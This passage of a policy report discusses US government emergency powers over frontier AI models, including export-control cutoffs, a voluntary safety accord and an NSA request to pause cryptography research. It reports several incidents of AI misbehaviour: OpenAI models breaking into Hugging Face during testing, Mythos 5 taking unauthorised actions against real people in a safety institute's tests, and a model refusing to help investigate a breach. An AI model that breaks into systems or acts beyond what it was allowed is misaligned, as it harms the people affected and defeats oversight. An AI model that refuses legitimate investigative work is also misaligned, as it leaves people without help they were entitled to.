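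The senators also asked how officials would avoid disrupting access for American customers, allies, critical infrastructure operators and foreign employees who posed no risk. They did not mention federal agencies separately, even though Mark Warner, one of the signatories, had described the NSA's tests with Mythos in June.

The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if needed. It is unclear whether they received a reply. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to publish its framework so that Congress could use it to write a law. Any private reply had therefore not settled the senators' first question, which was about public standards.

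### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, deals with how AI companies manage their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

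The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

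The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That has been a pressing concern since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

None of the published commitments limits what the government can do to a model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. A binding Accord would give the companies legal duties but would not necessarily protect them or their customers from a sudden order.

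The people carrying out the Accord may matter more to the NSA than its text. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force doing that work. He oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could object if another department were about to cut them off. But one of his vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's case for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

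### The request to pause cryptography research

In its most recent reported intervention, in the weeks before December 3, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. It also asked them to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The New York Times reported the requests, citing people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

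VandeHei's account is similar, but he attributes the request to the Trump administration. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

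In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause in the statement.

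No report says that the NSA used a legal order, but the agency may want firmer rules. It is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to limit how well commercial users can search for weaknesses with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. A clearance requirement would exclude most foreign researchers, since the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. The limits on commercial users might not affect agencies, which would let the NSA restrict a model's abilities without taking them away from its own staff.

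### Would any of these rules prevent a repeat?

Trump had already signed the executive order and a separate memorandum on AI for national security when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12, but neither document stopped him.

The executive order's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to the review process it creates. Lutnick relied on export-control law, and section 5 of the order leaves intact any power that the law gives a department. Lawyers doubt that export-control law covers remote use of a model, but the order did not change that law. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government in court.

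The June 5 memorandum, NSPM-11, comes closer to protecting the NSA because it bars companies from disabling AI systems that agencies depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, summarised this rule as no "kill switches". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) goes further by referring to any entity, "commercial or otherwise", which could be taken to include the Commerce Department. But the memorandum itself mentions only commercial entities and adversaries, and it has the same clause preserving departments' legal powers. The White House also planned a classified annex, due in early September, which could contain stronger instructions.

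The August framework is voluntary, so it would not take away powers that Congress has given to the Commerce Secretary. That would be true even if the framework, which is unpublished, includes terms that might require notice to companies or let a model that passes the review stay on the market. When Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, he expressly kept the option of bringing them back.

### The same order, issued today

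If the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter with the same terms this week about a model that the NSA's red teams use every day, the letter would take effect at once, even if the government had just spent 30 days reviewing the model. Officials had reportedly reviewed Fable 5 before its launch too.

Anthropic would then have to separate foreign users from Americans. It has not announced any system for checking nationality since June, so it might again switch off the model for everyone. The effect on the NSA would depend on how the agency gets the model:

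- **Through the ordinary commercial service:** The red teams would probably lose access along with everyone else, even though the letter would not forbid Anthropic to serve them.
- **Through a separate service for cleared Americans:** Anthropic could leave it running, because it would have no foreign users to exclude. A contract could require the company to do so without asking it to break the export rules.
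- **As a copy on the NSA's own network:** Anthropic probably could not switch it off, and the agency's American staff could lawfully continue. They might lose updates, or help from any foreign engineers at Anthropic.

The separate service and the private copy are safer mainly because of how they work. No published rule guarantees the NSA either one. The memorandum's deadline for making it easier to buy from several companies passed in early October. An agency with a second supplier would be less exposed to a cutoff, as long as its networks could run the other model. The public record does not show how far the NSA has got in arranging this.

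Lutnick could also exempt listed organisations and their foreign employees from the start, rather than two weeks later as he did in June. Adding a sentence that exempts federal agencies and their contractors would remove the company's main reason for cutting them off. Officials now know this, so a long interruption is less likely than it was in June, but they would still have to remember to include the exemption.

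The NSA's influence offers little protection against another cutoff. Officials reportedly consulted the agency about Amazon's findings before they acted on June 12, but its red teams still lost access to Mythos 5. The Pentagon could also remove a supplier without an export control, since in September an appeals court upheld its power to exclude Anthropic.

### Fast powers or a statutory process?

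The case for keeping fast emergency powers is that some dangers appear only after a model's release. If someone finds a way to unlock a model's hacking abilities, every hour it stays online gives attackers another chance to use them, and advance notice could prompt them to hurry. The best evidence may be classified, and a developer who stands to lose money is a poor judge of whether to withdraw its product. Requests work only if the company agrees. OpenAI agreed with GPT-5.6, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not agree on June 12. VandeHei, who is usually worried about bad AI governance, thought the government's quiet work with the companies on encryption looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

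The June order is a weak argument for such powers, because there was little public evidence of an urgent danger and the order took tools away from defenders. But the government could still need emergency powers in the future, even if it used them badly in June.

Supporters of a statute want Congress to decide who can restrict a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. She argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", Nolan reported. Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, also criticized the administration, fearing that it was building an unofficial licensing system more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

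The senators' economic argument for a statute is plausible, but their examples are weaker. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the June shutdown, which does not show that customers switched to its models. They also wrote that the victim of the OpenAI breach had to use a Chinese model to investigate because an American one refused to help. That incident is a good argument against overcautious safeguards, but it has little to do with sudden government orders.

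Congress would be slow to pass a statute, a technical threshold in it could go out of date within months, and publishing the details of a test could help developers or attackers evade it. Mayer Brown's lawyers pointed to an option that would not need a new law. The Commerce Department could identify the worrying technical features and publish a control on them under a temporary category in the export rules. Every developer would then know where the limit was, but the control would not by itself protect government users or settle whether remote access is an export.

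The two approaches are compatible. The senators wanted the government to be able to act quickly on genuine risks, and they asked for "standards for emergency action." Congress could let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model immediately but make the order expire within days unless officials gave the company their evidence and a chance to reply. It could also require every order to state what happens to federal users.

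An automatic exemption for those users would be riskier, because sometimes the danger is the model's own behaviour. An exemption would have made sense in June, when officials were worried about the model reaching the wrong people, because the NSA's testers were not among those people. In July, though, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, Nolan reported. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the tests do not show how Mythos 5 would behave inside the NSA. But if a model started to act like that on a classified network, the agency would need to stop using it at least as quickly as anyone else.
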